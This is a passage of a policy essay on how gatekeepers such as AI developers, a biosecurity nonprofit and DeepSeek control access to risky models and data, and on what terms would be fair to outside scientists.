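Structured access, as he describes it, needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from getting round the first kind, for instance by retraining the model to do something its developer had deliberately left out. Both are much easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's computers. A typical arrangement works as follows:

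1. An applicant tells the developer who she is and what she wants to do. The developer can refuse, or give her access to only some of the model's abilities.
2. The developer sets rules for use. With GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI generally allowed people to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and considered social media posts case by case.
3. The user logs in, and the developer monitors her requests and may limit their number. A limit also makes it harder to copy the model by training another one on its answers.
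4. If she breaks the rules, the developer blocks her. If one of the model's abilities turns out to be harmful, the developer can withdraw it from everyone.

Because of the last step, the developer does not need to predict every misuse before release.

Under this arrangement, scientists who study how models work cannot examine the model's internal workings themselves. Shevlane suggests that they could send the developer a program that does this, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would be useful, but the scientists would have to trust that the developer had run the program on the right model, and they would need to make a new request every time a result surprised them.

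Monitoring also lets the developer see what its users are working on. Shevlane mentions monitoring methods that protect privacy. Without them, a mathematician who fears that AI companies will exploit her ideas has to show those ideas to one of the companies in order to use its model.

### A paper whose data a third party releases

One of Shevlane's comparisons is with companies that make DNA to order, which have to screen orders to avoid supplying someone building a biological weapon. In October 2025 *Science* published a study of a weakness in this screening, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins. They produced more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences from the originals but might still work in the same way.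 Screening software, which looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, missed many of them.

The researchers told the software's makers before publishing and worked with them on a patch. Afterwards the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic.

Other scientists needed the sequences and code to check these results, but the same files could help someone design a protein that passes screening. The researchers therefore gave them to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts decide whether to grant access. Successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS can lift restrictions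 that are no longer needed. An endowment pays for the work.

This is close to what officials failed to set up for the bird flu papers. It was probably easier in 2025, because far fewer people needed these files than needed to know which flu mutations to watch for. But Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote the paper, so a scientist who wanted to challenge the study would have to apply to an organisation with some stake in it.

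IBBIS also has less control than a developer under structured access, because it hands over files, while the developer keeps the model and lets people use it. IBBIS cannot monitor what an approved reader does with her copy or take it back. If she passes it on and IBBIS finds out, it can only hold her to the agreement.

### The restricted models of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have used structured access for models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, mostly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered similarly capable models widely, and it planned to try the safeguards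 first on a less capable model.

Anthropic's test for wider access is whether the safeguards work. This is the right test, but Anthropic also judges whether the safeguards have passed it. Its first criterion for choosing users is whether they have important software to defend. That is sensible too, but it disadvantages a university group that wants to study the model itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It said it would widen access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. The restrictions have little effect on most scientists, who don't need Astra for hacking, but they prevent security researchers outside the programme from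 using the functions they most need to examine.

### DeepSeek's conditions for open weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek became known for models that anyone can download. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions under which it would withhold a model's weights.

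DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the most capable models anywhere, called frontier models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
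|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and a committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | A committee's approval, and a documented margin of safety below the company's "red lines" |

DeepSeek assesses its hosted service separately, so it could sell access to a model whose weights it had withheld. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that models intended for open release must be tested without the hosted service's safeguards. This is a good rule, because people who download the model will run it without those safeguards. At L2 the company must also consider releasing the weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源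 AI 风险管控文件*. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

A drawback of the comparison with other companies' models is that a model can stop needing approval without becoming any less dangerous. For example, if the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80, a new DeepSeek model that scores 70 falls in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval.

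This policy makes some sense, since attackers could now download a better model. But it also makes a rule out of the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted authors to disregard. If every developer of open-weight models adopted the policy, one careless release would make the next releases easier for all of them.

The red lines for L3 should be more stable, because they do not depend on what rivals have released. However, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as basing them mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Other developers are not much more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety policies on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe"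 or "acceptable" rather than anything measurable.

DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own management, security, legal, policy and other teams, and can invite outside experts when it needs them. The record of the safety margin stays inside the company, so if DeepSeek released an L3 model, outsiders would have to take the margin on trust, at least until they had tested the weights themselves. If it withheld the model, they could not test the weights at all. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) questions more generally whether companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

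The policy is still a considerable change for the company. The Bulgarian report cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers that found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Scientists who have access can also lose it, and the developer may not be the one who decides. When the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly establish who was a foreign national. American scientists therefore also lost access for 18 days, although the order did not apply to them.

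An interruption that short can be a nuisance or spoil a study. A sociologist might have classified 6,000 of 10,000 interviews with Fable 5 when the service stopped. She could wait, without knowing for how long, or finish with another model, but then she could not be sure whether a difference between the two sets of interviews came from the people or the models. If she had been using weights stored on her university's computers, a letter to the developer would not have stopped her work.

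The government decided to bar foreigners, and Anthropic decided how to comply. Scientists, unlike Anthropic, could not negotiate to get the models back. The order allowed exceptions with US permission, but applicants would have had to argue their case without specific details of the concern behind the order, which Anthropic says it lacked too.

A formal appeal would hardly have helped. Export regulations allow a person directly harmed by a Commerce Department decision to appeal to an under-secretary in the same department. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review. A scientist might still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or that the law did not cover AI models, but she could not have expected a ruling within 18 days.

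In practice Anthropic bargained on behalf of its users, but its interests only partly matched theirs. It wanted to sell the model again. A foreign doctoral student also had an interest in the rules for the next suspension, but no one was required to consult her about them.

### Concentrated power or no access

The suspension supports the old objection that controlled access concentrates power in a few companies and in the governments that can give them orders. Shevlane accepts that developers may make bad decisions, especially when they have something to sell, and that there may be nobody to hold them to account. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as governments already forbid shops from selling alcohol to children.

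He also doubts that giving everyone a technology spreads power. A person who downloads a model can use it as she likes but gains no say over how others use it. Some technologies also mainly help people who are already powerful. If software for monitoring workers became available to everyone, employers would use it on their staff, who could hardly insist on monitoring them in return.

This argument is convincing about surveillance but less so about research. A university group that holds a model's weights can test the developer's claims about it and publish the results without asking anyone. That gives the group some power over the developer, because false claims become riskier. The group loses this power if the developer can refuse its application for access or see every test as it runs.

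A more practical defence of controlled access is that scientists might otherwise get nothing. That depends on what the gatekeeper would do if it could not control access. Anthropic would probably not have published the weights of Mythos Preview, so the organisations it admitted gained access and nobody lost access they would otherwise have had. Wittmann and colleagues might have withheld their sequences entirely. But DeepSeek used to release its weights, so if it moves its best models to a hosted service, scientists will be worse off, even if the public is safer.

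An access programme can also put those left out at a disadvantage to those inside it. A small software company without access to Mythos Preview had the same flaws in its programs as before, while its larger competitors could find and repair theirs. Crootof credits OpenAI with reducing the advantage that closed publication gives large institutions by sharing GPT-2 with trusted partners, though sharing has this effect only if some of the partners are small. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which examines how universities have fallen behind companies in computing power, warns that access programmes could entrench existing inequalities among researchers. It recommends standard procedures for granting access, which could be set in the United States by a national programme that supplies researchers with computing power.

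A developer cannot justify its access terms just by showing that they are better than no access. If it can admit 50 research groups, it could choose them by the quality of their proposals, by lot, or by excluding any that have ever criticised it, and all three would be better than admitting nobody.

### What outsiders need from a gatekeeper

Several features would let scientists keep some influence over a model or result they can see only with permission, without requiring the gatekeeper to give up the final decision.

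- Published criteria would let applicants see in advance what they must prove, and let everyone else notice when the gatekeeper departs from them. A dishonest applicant can also write what the criteria call for, so the gatekeeper still has to check identities and references.
- A refused applicant should get a reason. The NSA often could not explain its objections to cryptographers without giving away secrets, but a gatekeeper can usually say whether the trouble was the applicant's identity, her purpose or the security of her computers. She can then correct a mistake or change her plan.
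- The person who hears an appeal should not be the one who refused. It would also help to publish how many people applied, how many were refused and how many won on appeal. A committee that never reverses itself may be very accurate or may not be listening, and without figures outsiders would not even know to ask.
- Every restriction needs a date for review, and a rule for what happens if nobody acts. If it lapses unless the gatekeeper renews it and gives reasons, neglect no longer keeps a result secret.
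- Someone other than the developer could choose the users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then worry less about losing access for publishing unflattering results, a worry that the contracts of outside evaluators have not removed.
- Users should get notice before a model disappears, except in an emergency, and scientists in the middle of a study should be able to finish it on the same version.
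- The developer should use its logs to look for misuse and keep them from its own researchers, so that applying for access does not mean handing ideas to a competitor.

Small developers could not afford all this. Shevlane suggests a central organisation that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities. A university laboratory that had trained a risky model could then offer access without running its own service or inventing its own rules. But a government could cut everyone off through this one organisation, and a thief who broke in could take every model at once, so it would need very good security.

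Applicants have little power to demand any of these terms. A company's own researchers can threaten to leave, but an outside scientist who refuses to use a model barely affects its developer. She has more power when the developer needs something from her, such as independent confirmation of a result. Otherwise the terms will have to come from those the developer cannot ignore, such as funders who pay for access on behalf of many universities, journals that decide what evidence they will accept, or legislators.
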